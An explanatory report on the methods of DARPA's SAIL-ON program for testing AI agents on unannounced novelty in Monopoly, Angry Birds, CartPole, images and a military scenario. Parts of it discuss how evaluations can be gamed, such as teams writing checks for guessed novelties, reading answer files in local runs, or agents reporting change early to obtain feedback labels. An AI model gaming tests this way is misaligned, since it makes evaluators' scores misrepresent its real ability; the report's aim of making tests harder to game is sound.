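# Independent evaluation of AI agents on unannounced novelty: the methods and results of DARPA's SAIL-ON program

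## What the SAIL-ON program set out to test

The Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty program, or SAIL-ON, ran from 2019 to 2023 under DARPA, the research agency of the United States Department of Defense. DARPA paid one group of teams to build AI agents (programs that take in a situation and choose an action or an answer) and another group to change the agents' tasks without warning. DARPA wanted to learn whether an agent could notice such a change by itself and keep doing its job. In the program's terms, an "open world" is a setting where conditions can change in ways that neither the agent nor its designers expected.

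One of the tasks was the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes the test from the perspective of a team that built an agent for it. The agent played 100 games in a row against three opponents programmed by the evaluators. In one of those games, the evaluators introduced a change that stayed in force for all later games. They might alter the number of properties in a color set, the rent on a property with a hotel, or the order of the properties around the board. The agent's designers did not know in advance which changes were possible.

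The agent could easily detect some changes because the simulator reported certain values to it directly. It could discover others only by playing. For example, it might have to sell a property to find out that the terms of sale had changed. To detect a loaded die, the agent kept a running estimate of how often each number came up. The team had considered training a large neural network in advance to judge positions but rejected the idea because nobody could say which version of the game to train it on.

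### What counts as novelty

DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty as a situation that violates implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. An explicit assumption is one the designer wrote down, such as the rule that rooks move in straight lines. An implicit assumption is built into the design without being stated. For example, a chess program that stores the board as an eight-by-eight grid assumes a board of that size, even if its author never thought of this as an assumption.

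Program manager Ted Senator used chess to explain the idea in DARPA's announcement, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019). He asked how an AI system would cope if, mid-game, the board grew, rooks began to move like bishops, or the goal changed to capturing all the opponent's pawns. The system would have to recognize that the world had changed, characterize the change, adapt its response and then update its model of the world.

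Researchers disagree about whether novelty depends on what a particular agent assumes. DARPA judged novelty against the agent's own model of the world, so the same change could be novel to one agent and familiar to another. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) instead defines novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has seen before. This definition is meant to make agents easier to compare, since under an agent-relative definition two agents face the same novelty only if they have identical histories. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues, 2022) describes a test protocol that partly satisfies both definitions by training agents on examples of the normal task and none from the changed one.

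Most older machine learning methods for coping with change address other problems, such as gradual drift, where a system can keep up by making many small corrections. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), an overview that Senator co-wrote, restricts the field to sudden, unannounced changes that leave the agent little time and few examples to learn from. This rules out the usual form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, typically over millions of attempts.

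Developers of self-driving cars deal with the unexpected by collecting data from many vehicles, retraining the software and releasing a new version. In DARPA's announcement, Senator doubted that this would work for military vehicles traveling off-road in hostile territory, because collecting comparable data over millions of miles would be impractical. A SAIL-ON agent had to adapt while in use, without waiting for developers to retrain it.

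Open-set classification comes closer. It assigns inputs to known classes and flags any that belong to none of them, such as a letter among images of digits. DARPA objected that the technique works only for well-defined tasks like this and does not apply when the task, the goals or the environment change during use. New classes still counted as novelty in SAIL-ON. Holder and colleagues give the example of a new disease in medical images, and they expect a good system to both flag the unfamiliar image and learn to tell the new class from the old ones.

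### The complaint about self-made tests

DARPA criticized AI research as it stood in 2019 for depending on massive training sets in which the rules, goals and environment never changed, and for lacking a systematic measure of novelty. It also objected that when researchers did test a system's response to novelty, they created the novelty themselves, for systems they had designed.

A test of that kind tends to overstate how well the system adapts. Suppose a team intends to test its Monopoly agent with a loaded die. While building the agent, the team will naturally give it a routine that counts rolls, even with no intention of cheating. The agent will then pass because the team decided beforehand what it should watch, and it might still fail if the order of the properties changed. Holder and colleagues argue that a novelty is not truly unanticipated when the same person designs and evaluates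 the agent, and that such experiments misrepresent what an agent can do in an open world. They connect the practice with over-engineered applications that fail after deployment, but do not estimate how much it inflates results.

DARPA responded by putting a firewall between the people who designed agents and the people who evaluated them, and by requiring every agent to work in several domains. A domain is a task environment, such as a particular game. An agent that succeeds through special knowledge of Monopoly can't use that knowledge in a shooting game.

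### Schedule, teams and domains

DARPA announced SAIL-ON on February 14, 2019, and published the call for proposals a month later. It planned 42 months of work in three phases. The first, lasting 18 months, would establish the infrastructure and initial capabilities. The next two, lasting 12 months each, would bring harder challenges and a final evaluation on a military application. The target start was October 1, 2019, but Baker's article for the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?*, puts the actual start in November. Holder and colleagues give 2023 as the closing year, which is consistent with a 42-month run from November 2019.

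Ten agent teams, designated Technical Area 2 (TA2), and six evaluation teams, designated Technical Area 1 (TA1), took part. A government team under Technical Area 3 was responsible for verifying results and running the military evaluation. Each evaluation team supplied at least one domain and wrote a novelty generator for it, which is software that produces changed versions of the domain. DARPA asked for generators whose output the agent teams could not easily predict, and preferred software that composes new situations to software that picks from a long prepared list. Baker reports that DARPA had allocated $1.2 million to the joint team from the Information Sciences Institute and Purdue University, which supplied Monopoly, and that more funding was likely to follow.

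Most of the domains were interactive, so the agent's actions affected what happened next:

- Angry Birds, where the player launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs sheltering among blocks
- CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright
- Minecraft, a world of blocks in which the player gathers materials and builds
- Monopoly
- VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom

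The perceptual domains were image recognition and activity recognition (naming what people in a video are doing). DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics*, the documentation for the program's scoring software, also lists document transcription.

An agent can test whether something has changed in one group of domains but not in the other. In Monopoly, for example, it can make a sale and check the proceeds. An image classifier cannot run such a test because nothing it does alters the next image, so it depends on feedback about its answers.

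By the end of the program, each agent had to handle every type of novelty in three domains and in a separate military domain. To prepare for the military work, Chadwick, Chao and colleagues were matching possible military novelties to the program's general types, so that they could measure agents in military settings with the same techniques as in the laboratory experiments (*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, 2023).

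### The parts of a trial

An instance is one unit of the task, such as one game of Monopoly, one level of Angry Birds, or one image. A trial is an ordered run of instances, normal at first and changed from some point onward. The agent does not know where this switch point is. Under the protocol of Pinto and colleagues, the agent gets a single attempt at each instance, in a fixed order. For every instance, the evaluators record the agent's score and its estimate of the probability that a change has occurred. The agent may learn during the trial, but the evaluators reset it to its initial state before the next one. They repeat the trial many times and vary the switch point.

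The evaluators judge an agent's score by comparing it with the score of a baseline agent, which is strong at the normal task but has no mechanism for handling novelty.

In a hypothetical Monopoly trial, the baseline agent wins about 60 percent of its games until the switch point at game 40, when a rule changes. Its share of wins then drops to 30 percent and stays there because it keeps playing as if the rule had not changed. An agent that can adapt starts at the same level and suffers a similar drop, but its results improve as it works out what changed. By game 70 it is again winning 60 percent of its games, or more if the new rule can be exploited.

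A robust agent shows no such dip because it can handle the novelty without adapting. Holder and colleagues report that this happened in some cases, where the agent's method did not depend on the detail the evaluators had changed. For instance, a Monopoly agent that reads the current rents from the game before every move will handle a change in rents whether or not it detects the change. Good scores after the switch point therefore don't prove that an agent detected the novelty, and the program measured detection and task performance separately.

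Some participants thought robustness was too modest a goal. In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue for "antifragile" systems. Their example is the immune system, which withstands adverse events and gets better at handling them.

### The eight types of novelty

DARPA wanted agents to face many kinds of change, so the program needed a way to classify them. The call for proposals included a prototype list, which DARPA described as a starting point and invited applicants to correct. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report a Monopoly evaluation that used three broad types: new classes of object or action, changed attributes such as rents, and changed representations such as the position of properties. The program later settled on eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with examples from chess.

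| Category | Type | What is new | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entities | Objects | Things that have no goals | The board has more columns |
| Single entities | Agents | Other actors that have goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Single entities | Actions | The behavior of other agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Static relationships between entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
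| Multiple entities | Interactions | Behavior that affects several entities | Capturing an opponent's piece also costs the agent a piece |
| Complex phenomena | Environment | Conditions that do not depend on a specific entity | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Complex phenomena | Goals | The objectives of other agents | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win |
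| Complex phenomena | Events | Changes of state that are not all the direct result of an agent's deliberate action | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

Evaluation teams used the list to make a wide range of changes and to find out which types defeated an agent. *NovPhy* (2023), a set of tests in Angry Birds, includes novelties of all eight types. The program's guidance excluded ordinary variety, so an extra pig of the usual kind is not a novelty, because it is a new object of an existing type, but a pig that floats in the air is.

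Participants called the list the "novelty hierarchy," but Molineaux and colleagues explain that the name is historical and that the types have no required order. They also acknowledge that the wording was loose enough for groups to apply different standards. According to the guidance, for example, researchers would disagree about what makes behavior goal-oriented, which is the criterion for separating agents from objects. The goals category is also unclear. Its description refers to the objectives of other agents, but its chess example is a new condition for winning, which would normally apply to both players.

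To remove the ambiguity, Molineaux and colleagues wrote a formal test for each type of novelty. They describe a domain in a logical language and check which part of the description a change alters. A change counts as an action novelty if it alters the preconditions or effects of other agents' actions, and as a goal novelty if it replaces the calculation of performance. These tests appeared in 2023, too late to apply to most of the program's evaluations.

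The agent teams knew the general types of novelty but not the particular changes their agents would face. In the last phase, the agents had to describe each novelty in terms of the hierarchy. Changes of the same type could differ in difficulty, and in the Monopoly evaluation the evaluators labeled changes within each type easy, medium or hard.

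## Separating the people who build agents from the people who design novelties

The agent teams knew which types of novelty to expect, so a SAIL-ON evaluation depended on keeping the specific changes secret. DARPA had to keep them secret for more than three years, while the same teams met about twice a year, shared software and helped write the list of types. It relied mainly on having one set of organizations build the agents and another design the novelties.

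### The three Technical Areas

Each evaluation team (TA1) had to build a domain and its novelty generator, place each generated change in the novelty hierarchy, and propose a way to measure how hard such changes would be for an AI system. The teams also maintained the hierarchy together, and DARPA expected a revised version every six months.

Each agent team (TA2) had to state in its proposal what help its system would need from the evaluators, such as being told that a change had occurred or what type of change it was. DARPA asked bidders to explain how they would minimize this help.

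The government team (TA3) came from government laboratories and federally funded research centers. It was to check the agents in every phase. For the military test, it would draw up selection criteria in Phase 1, build a novelty generator in Phase 2 and run the evaluation in Phase 3.

*Characterizing Novelty in the DOD Domain* (Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues, 2022) describes the military scenario. An AI agent flies a fighter jet against an ammunition store defended by surface-to-air missile sites. It assesses danger with a risk map based on an assumed missile range. In one novelty, the missiles reach farther than that, so a route that looks safe on the map takes the jet within range.

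The separation was weaker in this test than in the others. DARPA made the government team responsible for any tailoring the agents needed, so the team that designed the military novelties would also adapt the agents to face them. An engineer who knows that missile ranges will change might have the agent check the range often, without meaning to give it an advantage.

### Rules for bidders

An organization could apply to be both an evaluation team and an agent team, but it had to submit separate proposals. In both, it had to explain how it would keep its agent from gaining an advantage when tested against its own generator. DARPA suggested that the organization either prevent its agent researchers from passing information to its generator researchers or agree to have its agent tested in other teams' domains, but bidders could choose other methods.

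Besides wanting a fair contest, DARPA was concerned that a generator might subtly favor one technical approach. Suppose a laboratory that specializes in planning software writes its novelties as neat changes to the rules of a game. A planner can adapt to such a change by editing one rule, while a neural network may need many games to adjust. The laboratory's own agent would then do well even if nobody had leaked anything.

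DARPA allowed only one evaluation team per domain. Each domain had to serve at least two agent teams, and each agent had to face several domains, though not all of them, so an agent's results did not depend on just one evaluation team's idea of a good novelty. But because a single team designed all the changes in Monopoly, nobody could tell whether an agent struggled because of the game or because of that team's habits.

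### What an evaluation team had to supply

DARPA required a domain for which an AI solution already existed, such as a chess program or an image classifier with known performance. This gave the evaluators a baseline. Without one, they could not tell whether an agent failed because of the change or because it had never been good at the task.

The evaluation team then had to build a generator that could produce progressively harder changes at every level of the hierarchy. The team also had to specify an application programming interface (API), a defined way for programs to exchange data, so that several agent teams could connect their systems to the same domain.

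DARPA also asked evaluation teams to expose the hidden assumptions in existing AI solutions, which is a practical way to find novelties. For example, a designer who notices that a Monopoly program is written for two dice can change the number of dice.

Of the challenges for evaluation teams, DARPA gave the most weight to making the novelties hard to predict for both the agents and the researchers who built them. Random selection can do much to make novelties unpredictable for an agent, which can draw only on its training and play. Researchers are harder to surprise because they read the evaluators' papers, attend the same meetings and know what can be changed in a game.

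### GNOME, the Monopoly simulator

The Monopoly evaluation team built a simulator called GNOME (Generating Novelty in Open-world Multi-agent Environments). In *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) explain how GNOME kept agents and novelties separate. Although the paper is dated 2025, it describes the arrangements of around 2020.

An agent connects to GNOME through a decision-making interface and can use any method to make its decisions. Two of the first three agent teams tested used methods such as probabilistic reasoning and planning instead of reinforcement learning. The novelty generator is separate from the rest of the simulator, so the developers could publish the rest and keep the generator private.

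They had two generators. They published an example generator with the simulator so that agent teams could test their own systems. For the official evaluations, they used a second, undisclosed generator, which drew on a library of about 45 to 50 novelties of varying type and expected difficulty.

The developers demonstrated some of the public examples at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2020. Visitors could raise the number of dice from two to as many as five, which affects which properties are worth owning. Boardwalk is two squares past Park Place, so with two dice a player on Park Place has a 1/36 chance of landing on Boardwalk next, by rolling a double one. With three dice that is impossible, because the lowest roll is three. Neighboring properties of one color therefore earn less as a group, while the four railroads, which are spread around the board, remain valuable.

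A novelty designer also has to know whether a change matters. In Monopoly, a player must normally own both Boardwalk and Park Place before building on either. If the designer gives Boardwalk a color of its own, its owner can build there without buying anything else, and a good agent should take advantage of this. Giving both properties the same new color doesn't change the strategy.

Some changes disrupt the test itself. In one example, GNOME turned every property green except Boardwalk and Park Place. When different players owned those two, neither would sell, and the game tended to go on forever because each player kept collecting money for passing Go.

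A change can also crash an agent for trivial reasons. A program written for eight color names might stop working when given a ninth, which would reveal a programming error but little about the agent's ability to adapt. The developers designed GNOME to make such crashes less likely, and they usually ran each agent before the formal evaluation to check that it worked.

The interface could also give novelties away. For instance, an unfamiliar entry in the game data might alert an agent to a change before it affected play. Kejriwal and Thomas expected agent teams not to exploit such cues deliberately. Agents were to use only their prior model of the game and what any player could observe. Kejriwal and Thomas acknowledge that this required good faith, since separating the teams could not enforce it.

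### What agent teams saw before an evaluation

The developers of the Monopoly simulator GNOME evaluated an agent built by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues. The team could refer to the simulator's code and a published description of the opponents, and knew the three-hour limit on each game and how the agent would be scored. Afterward, the team received its scores for each type and difficulty level of novelty, along with those of the best competitor. When it published its paper in 2021, the evaluators still had not told it what the novelties were.

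The table sets out what agent teams had before a Monopoly evaluation, according to both groups.

| Information | Available to agent teams? | Form it took in Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator and interface | Yes | Public code |
| Normal instances | Yes | Games under the standard rules |
| Sample novelties | Yes | A public example generator |
| Types of novelty and scoring rules | Yes | Definitions that the program's teams discussed together |
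| Results of earlier rounds | Yes | Scores by type and difficulty |
| Novelties from earlier rounds | Some | Small sets that the evaluators released from time to time |
| Novelties in the coming round | No | A private generator |
| Switch point | No | A setting that varied between trials |

For images and video, client software connected an agent to an evaluation server. According to DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)*, the client opens a session by sending the server a list of tests and hints, and the agent then receives the items in small batches. The agent has to detect the novelty itself in one version of the test, while in the other, which the documentation calls "with red light," the evaluators tell it when the novelty begins. Comparing the two can show whether an agent fails because it misses the change or because it cannot handle it.

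DARPA SAIL-ON's *Source code for sail_on_client.harness.par_harness* shows that the client sends the agent's predictions to a server and downloads feedback, which it saves by session, test and round. The agent can therefore take the test without the full set of correct answers on its machine.

DARPA SAIL-ON also supplied a local version that runs without a server and reads the correct answers from files that the evaluation team provides. This was convenient for development, but anyone with the files could look up the answers, so a local run is a blind test only if someone else controls them.

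GNOME's developers ran the agents themselves, so they could watch how each one played. Kejriwal and Thomas call experiments of this kind "double-blind," meaning that the teams that build the agents are independent of those that introduce the novelties. The term is stricter in medicine, where neither patients nor the researchers treating them know who is receiving which treatment. An evaluator who has seen an agent play could, even unintentionally, choose later novelties that are easier or harder for it.

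### Sharing and secrecy in the same solicitation

DARPA's call for proposals also contained instructions that worked against secrecy. DARPA told evaluation teams to give agent teams their generator software, with documentation and technical support, for use in evaluation. In return, agent teams had to share their results and comment on the generator. Every contract would contain a clause requiring the teams to exchange the information they needed for joint work. DARPA could reject any proposal that lacked a plan for being open with other participants.

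Taken literally, these instructions would have given the generator to the teams whose agents it was supposed to surprise. A generator that composes changes at random could still surprise those agents, because a team that read the code would learn what kinds of change are possible but not which ones would come up in the evaluation. With a prepared list, the team could study every entry. This makes DARPA's stated preference for unpredictable generators over large prepared sets easier to understand.

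GNOME's developers resolved the conflict by making one generator public for agent teams to use in development and keeping the other private. The private generator relied on a library small enough for a team to prepare for every item, so sharing it would have spoiled the test.

DARPA recognized that agent teams would also need their own generators for research, and it encouraged them to share these with each other. Sharing them did not expose the hidden novelties, and it could make development tests more demanding because a team could try its agent on changes another team devised.

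### How hidden changes become guessable

An agent team may guess a change even if the evaluators keep it secret. In *A multi agent simulator for generating novelty in monopoly*, Kejriwal and Thomas (2021) describe the novelty as only "potentially unanticipated" by an agent's developers.

Monopoly has a limited number of parts, including dice, properties, rents, colors, cards and the order of the squares. A team that knows the types of novelty can go through them and consider how each might change. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues gave their agent routines to detect added or missing dice, dice with extra sides, and dice that favored some numbers. GNOME's public examples included extra dice, and its developers discuss a biased die as a further possibility. This overlap suggests that agent designers could think of some of the same changes as the evaluators without seeing the private library. It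 does not show that the team copied the public examples, since dice are an obvious thing to change.

Repeated evaluations gave the teams more information to prepare with. SAIL-ON held three major evaluations, each adding new types of novelty and new domains. In the hierarchy that Chadwick and colleagues present, objects belong to Phase 1, the types from agents to interactions belong to Phase 2, and the remaining three belong to Phase 3. A team could therefore concentrate on the types that were due next. It could also use scores from earlier rounds to find its agent's weaknesses, and study the novelties released after those rounds to learn how the evaluators thought.

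Chadwick and colleagues credit 17 organizations with contributing to the hierarchy, including both agent builders (at Tufts University, Xerox PARC and Charles River Analytics) and evaluation teams (at the University of Southern California and the Australian National University). According to Holder and colleagues, the agent and evaluation teams also agreed on the language in which agents described novelties in the final phase. Such a language is useful for scoring, but agent designers can also learn from it which features of a domain the evaluators consider changeable.

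The same slides gave public examples of military novelties in October 2022, when the team was still planning the simulated battles for its tests. The examples covered eight types of novelty. For instance, a missile site might become mobile or turn out to be a decoy, or a broken sensor might send false data. If the later evaluation used changes like these, an attentive agent team could have prepared for them.

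Some preparation of this kind is legitimate, such as having an agent track every rent and price to make it robust. The result becomes misleading when a team writes a separate check for each change it expects, because a high score then reflects how well the team guessed the changes. DARPA's requirement for several domains made this strategy more laborious, but a determined team could still write checks for three domains.

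Evaluators can slow the leakage by rotating the novelties. GNOME's developers released small sets after use and kept the rest for later rounds. This helps agent teams learn from their failures without exposing the whole library. But with only about 50 novelties, every release leaves fewer for later rounds. Rotation also makes progress harder to measure, since an agent may score higher in the second round only because the new novelties are easier. Evaluators could reduce this problem by repeating a few novelties in every round and never releasing them.

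Novelty designers can also generate new changes for each round. GNOME could combine novelties and choose settings at random, such as varying the number of dice between three and five from game to game. Random settings prevent a team from preparing for one exact value. They give less protection against a team that has guessed the type of change, since an agent that counts the dice will notice three as easily as five.

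People who invent every change by hand are limited by their own imagination. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) describes a process that combines software generation with human judgment, and reports a test of it on GNOME. Software can produce many changes that make no difference to play, so the researchers measured how much each change affected a baseline agent trained by reinforcement learning. They ran 20 sets of 10,000 games to establish the agent's normal performance. They rated a change as having low viability if its effect was between 0.66 and 4 percent, medium viability if it was between 4 and 9 percent, and high viability if it was above 9 percent.

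The evaluators can apply this filter without examining the agents under test, and so without tailoring the novelties to any one of them. Its weakness is that it selects changes that affect one baseline agent, so it might miss changes that cause trouble for an agent that plays differently.

### Letting outsiders check the results

Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the novelties and the schemes for generating them made it hard for peer reviewers to verify results, but they consider the practice essential for building open-world agents.

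The 2021 Monopoly paper illustrates the difficulty. Readers can inspect the simulator, see how the agent chooses its moves, and see how it scored on changes that the evaluators labeled "hard." But they cannot find out what those changes were, judge whether the label was fair, or run the agent again under the same conditions. If an agent does well on hard changes, outside readers cannot tell whether it adapts well or the evaluators misjudged the difficulty.

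The Monopoly evaluators received their funding separately from the agent teams, and DARPA assigned the government team to verify the agents independently. These internal safeguards make it less likely that an agent team could inflate its own scores, but they do not help a reviewer check the evaluators' work.

Secrecy matters most before an evaluation, because a team can build its agent around novelties that are public. The test would then have the same flaw as the self-made tests that DARPA criticized. After the evaluation, secrecy is useful only if the evaluators plan to use the same novelties again. Once SAIL-ON ended in 2023, keeping its novelties hidden could help only with later programs or tests of later agents.

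Evaluators could therefore publish the novelties once they finish using them. To let others repeat the test, they would also need to release the difficulty labels, the baseline agent, the random settings and the records of play, and the agent team would have to provide its software exactly as it was when tested. DARPA had laid some of the groundwork by strongly encouraging open-source terms for the program's products. GNOME's periodic releases show that evaluators could publish some of their novelties while the program was still running.

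Publication would let outsiders recalculate the scores, challenge the difficulty labels and look for accidental cues in the interface. It could not prove that the agent team had been unaware of the novelties beforehand, so outsiders would still depend on the evaluators' records of who had access to the private generator. The published novelties could also no longer serve as a blind test, because designers of later agents could have studied them.

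## Running a blind trial

SAIL-ON's evaluators hid both the novelty and when it would appear, because an agent that knows when a change will come can easily detect it, even if it knows nothing else about the change. The steps below combine the general protocol of Pinto and colleagues with the instructions that Washington State University (WSU) published with its software for testing agents in CartPole and VizDoom.

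1. Train the agent on normal instances and save a copy.
2. Start the trial with normal instances, in a fixed order.
3. Switch to changed instances at an undisclosed point, and keep the change in force.
4. Record the task score and the reported probability of change at every instance.
5. Restore the saved copy before the next trial.

### Why each step is there

Training on normal instances teaches the agent what ordinary conditions look like, so it can compare them with what it sees later. If training included changed instances, the agent would already be familiar with the changes when it encountered them later.

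Pinto and colleagues fix the order of the instances, so the agent cannot choose which to attempt and always gets the normal ones first. An agent that could skip around in a set of Angry Birds levels might try a few from each end, notice that they differ, and then search for the point where the novel levels begin.

The single attempt matters because the evaluators measure delay and recovery by counting instances. If an agent could replay the first changed level 20 times, it would gain 20 levels' worth of experience while the evaluators counted one instance.

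Keeping the change in force gives the agent time to adapt and a fair chance to tell the change from bad luck, since strange dice rolls across 50 games of Monopoly are much stronger evidence of a change than a single strange roll. Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know a trial contains only one change, so an agent that has reported it should keep reporting it until the trial ends.

The evaluators ask the agent at every instance for the probability that something has changed, so that they can tell when it detected the change. If an agent decides at game 60 that the rules changed at game 40, the detection is dated to game 60. In the protocol of Pinto and colleagues, the agent also states a threshold, and the evaluators treat any probability above it as a report of change.

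The reset ensures that every trial tests the same agent. Without it, an agent that met a loaded die in the first trial would be watching for one in the second, and its average delay would mix first encounters with later ones. Within a trial, the agent keeps what it learns from one instance to the next, because the evaluators want to measure that learning.

WSU's software starts each trial by calling a reset function, which the agent team must write so that it restores the saved model. A file or counter that the team forgot to reset could carry information into the next trial. Evaluators can avoid this risk by deleting the running agent and starting a fresh copy themselves.

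Because the trials are independent, several copies of an agent can run different trials at the same time. In WSU's system, if a copy makes no progress on a trial for an hour, the server discards the partial results and gives the trial to the next copy that requests one.

### System detection and given detection

SAIL-ON's documentation uses "system detection" for the version of a test without the "red light" signal and "given detection" for the version with it. The signal's content depended on the domain.

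| Domain | System detection | Given detection |
|---|---|---|
| Images and video | No signal about where the change begins | The ID of the image or video where the change begins |
| CartPole | A marker reading "null" (unknown) throughout | A marker reading "true" or "false" for each attempt at balancing the pole |

In DARPA SAIL-ON's published workflow for images and video, the ID comes before the batches of items, so the agent can know in advance where the change will occur. A CartPole agent finds out only when it reaches a changed attempt. According to *CartPole Domain*, a guide to that task, the marker arrives with the sensor readings and stays the same throughout an attempt.

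Neither signal describes the change. WSU described it separately, in hints with five levels of detail. The lowest level is empty, the second gives the type of novelty, and the next three add, in turn, the entity affected, the attribute and the direction of the change. For a heavier cart, the full hint would be type 1, "cart," "mass" and "increase." WSU's test sequence uses all five levels in given detection and only the empty hint in system detection.

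Suppose a Monopoly agent wins 60 percent of its games before a rule change, then 35 percent in system detection and 55 percent in given detection after it. The difference of 20 percentage points is the effect of having to find the change, including any time lost before noticing it and any harm from false alarms. If the agent won 35 percent in both conditions, a better detector would not help, and its designers should work on adaptation instead. The comparison works best if both conditions use the same trials, so that luck is not mistaken for skill.

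Even a perfect detector could not close the whole gap. Nobody can tell from the first roll that a die has become slightly loaded, but an agent in the given-detection condition knows immediately that something is different.

The documentation does not make clear how much the agent knew in system detection. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Protocol API*, a reference for the image and video software, lists an integer setting, "pre_novelty_batches", for initializing an agent. The reference does not define it, but the name suggests the number of batches before the change. If this was a guaranteed minimum, agents could have safely used those batches to calibrate their detectors. If it was exact, it would have revealed the switch point to within a batch. The software also accepts optional hints in both conditions. Interpreting a system detection score therefore requires knowing how the evaluators set both options.

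### Feedback in interactive and perceptual domains

An attempt at CartPole lasts up to 200 time steps of 0.02 seconds, or four seconds in all. After every action, the agent learns what share of that time it has kept the pole up. Holder and colleagues point out that such an agent must decide how to divide its effort between exploring the change and exploiting what it already knows.

An image classifier has to request feedback on its answers. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Feedback* sets out when an agent could ask:

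- The agent must already have declared that a change has occurred.
- It must have submitted its prediction for the item.
- The item must belong to the most recent batch.
- The request must fit within a budget, which was 10 percent for evaluations.

If the budget applies to each batch, an agent that has just classified 50 images can ask about five of them. The answer is either one of the known classes or "unknown." A classifier trained on ten animal species would therefore learn that a picture shows none of the ten, but not which new species it is. For document transcription, the feedback could also be an edit distance, the number of single-character corrections needed to turn the agent's text into the correct text.

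An agent receives labels only after it has made its predictions and declared a change. It therefore can't copy the answers, and if it misses the change, it gets no labels to learn from. Missing a change does more harm in image recognition than in Monopoly, where an agent that never reports anything can still see that it is losing money. The gap between system detection and given detection also partly reflects these lost labels.

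The declaration rule gives agents a reason to report a change too early. A false alarm spoils the detection result for that trial, but it gives the agent labels that may raise its classification score. Evaluators would notice this strategy only if they looked at both scores together.

### How agents and servers exchanged information

DARPA SAIL-ON's *Welcome to Sail-On Client’s documentation!* describes the client used for images and video as an open-source library for vision-centered agents. Its exchange with the evaluation server went as follows, according to DARPA SAIL-ON:

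1. The client names the domain and the type of test, and the server returns a list of test IDs.
2. The client opens a session for those tests and receives a session ID.
3. It requests a batch, and the server returns the addresses of the images or videos.
4. The agent processes the batch, and the client posts the results.
5. The client may request feedback on particular items.
6. After the last batch, the client closes the session and sends its logs.

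The results include the probability that the world has changed and a score for each class. With ten known classes, the agent gives 11 scores, because a single "unknown" class covers everything else. The agent may freely change its internal model during the test, but it must keep to those 11 options. Another version of the test, in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)*, let agents divide the unknown items into new classes, but DARPA did not use it in its evaluations.

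Sending items in batches weakens the fixed order slightly, because an agent can examine the whole batch before it answers and use the last image to help judge the first. The client also had an option to compute numerical descriptions of every image in the dataset and save them for reuse. This saves time, but it gives the agent access to information about later images from the start of the trial. Evaluators who allow it have to trust that the agent's code uses only the current batch.

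The interactive domains needed a faster exchange. In CartPole, the server sends the positions and velocities of the cart, the pole and the other objects, and the agent replies with one of five actions: left, right, forward, backward or nothing. The next readings depend on that reply, so the agent cannot see them in advance. After each attempt, the agent also reports how likely each type of novelty is.

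### Choosing the length and number of trials

The Australian National University team, which worked on Angry Birds with DARPA funding, published the settings of two experiments. In one, Pinto and colleagues tested two agents to demonstrate their scoring methods. *Science Birds Novelty* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) describes the other, a public competition held in 2021 that followed the same protocol but was not one of SAIL-ON's own evaluations.

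| Setting | Pinto and colleagues | 2021 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Novelties | 18 | 6 |
| Trials per novelty | 50 | 10 |
| Normal levels before the switch | 10 to 20 | 0 to 10 |
| Changed levels after the switch | 100 | 40 |
| Additional trials with no change | None listed | 10 |
| Levels played by each agent | 99,000 to 108,000 | About 3,500 |

A long run of normal instances gives an agent more chances to raise a false alarm. If a trial has no normal instances, evaluators cannot observe a false alarm, and an agent that reports a change at the first level will be right. This may have happened in the competition, where an agent called Shiro detected the change correctly in only 5 percent of trials, always at the first changed level. An agent that announced a change at the start of every trial would get this result if one trial in 20 began with a changed level, but Xue and colleagues do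 not explain how Shiro made its reports.

The run after the switch has to be long enough for a slow agent to detect the change and recover. One agent that Pinto and colleagues tested needed about 53 changed levels on average to report one novelty, so a trial with 40 would have missed many of those detections. The length also has to suit the scoring method. For images, video and documents, DARPA SAIL-ON measured an agent's eventual performance over the last 100 items of a test, so a test with fewer than 100 changed items would have mixed normal items into that score.

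Varying the switch point stops an agent from succeeding by reporting a change at a fixed time. By default, WSU's public software switches after 30 percent of the trial. This is convenient for development, but a designer who knows the setting and the trial length could program the agent to report a change at the switch point.

Running more trials makes the results more precise. If an agent detects a change correctly half the time, 50 trials will measure that rate to within about 14 percentage points at the 95 percent confidence level. With ten trials, the margin is about 31 points, which is too wide to distinguish most agents from one another.

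Adding conditions multiplies the number of trials. In WSU's software, ten trials for each combination of eight novelties and three difficulty levels add up to 240 under system detection. Running the given-detection condition at all five hint levels adds another 1,200.

Evaluators can learn more from a limited number of trials by controlling the random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as starting positions or the order of shuffled cards. Running two agents on the same seeds removes much of the luck from the comparison. WSU let users fix one seed for a whole experiment, which keeps the normal variety between attempts, or use the same seed for every attempt, which removes it. An agent tested only with identical attempts might appear excellent at detecting novelty because any difference between attempts would signal a change.

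### Trials with no change

A no-change trial consists entirely of normal instances. SAIL-ON's software allowed for such trials, but the public documents do not establish that the official evaluations used them. WSU's internal system had a setting for "level-0 novelty," meaning normal instances. DARPA SAIL-ON's definitions for image, video and document tests allow the instances after the switch to be at level 0, but the same page lists only novelty levels 1 to 3 as under test.

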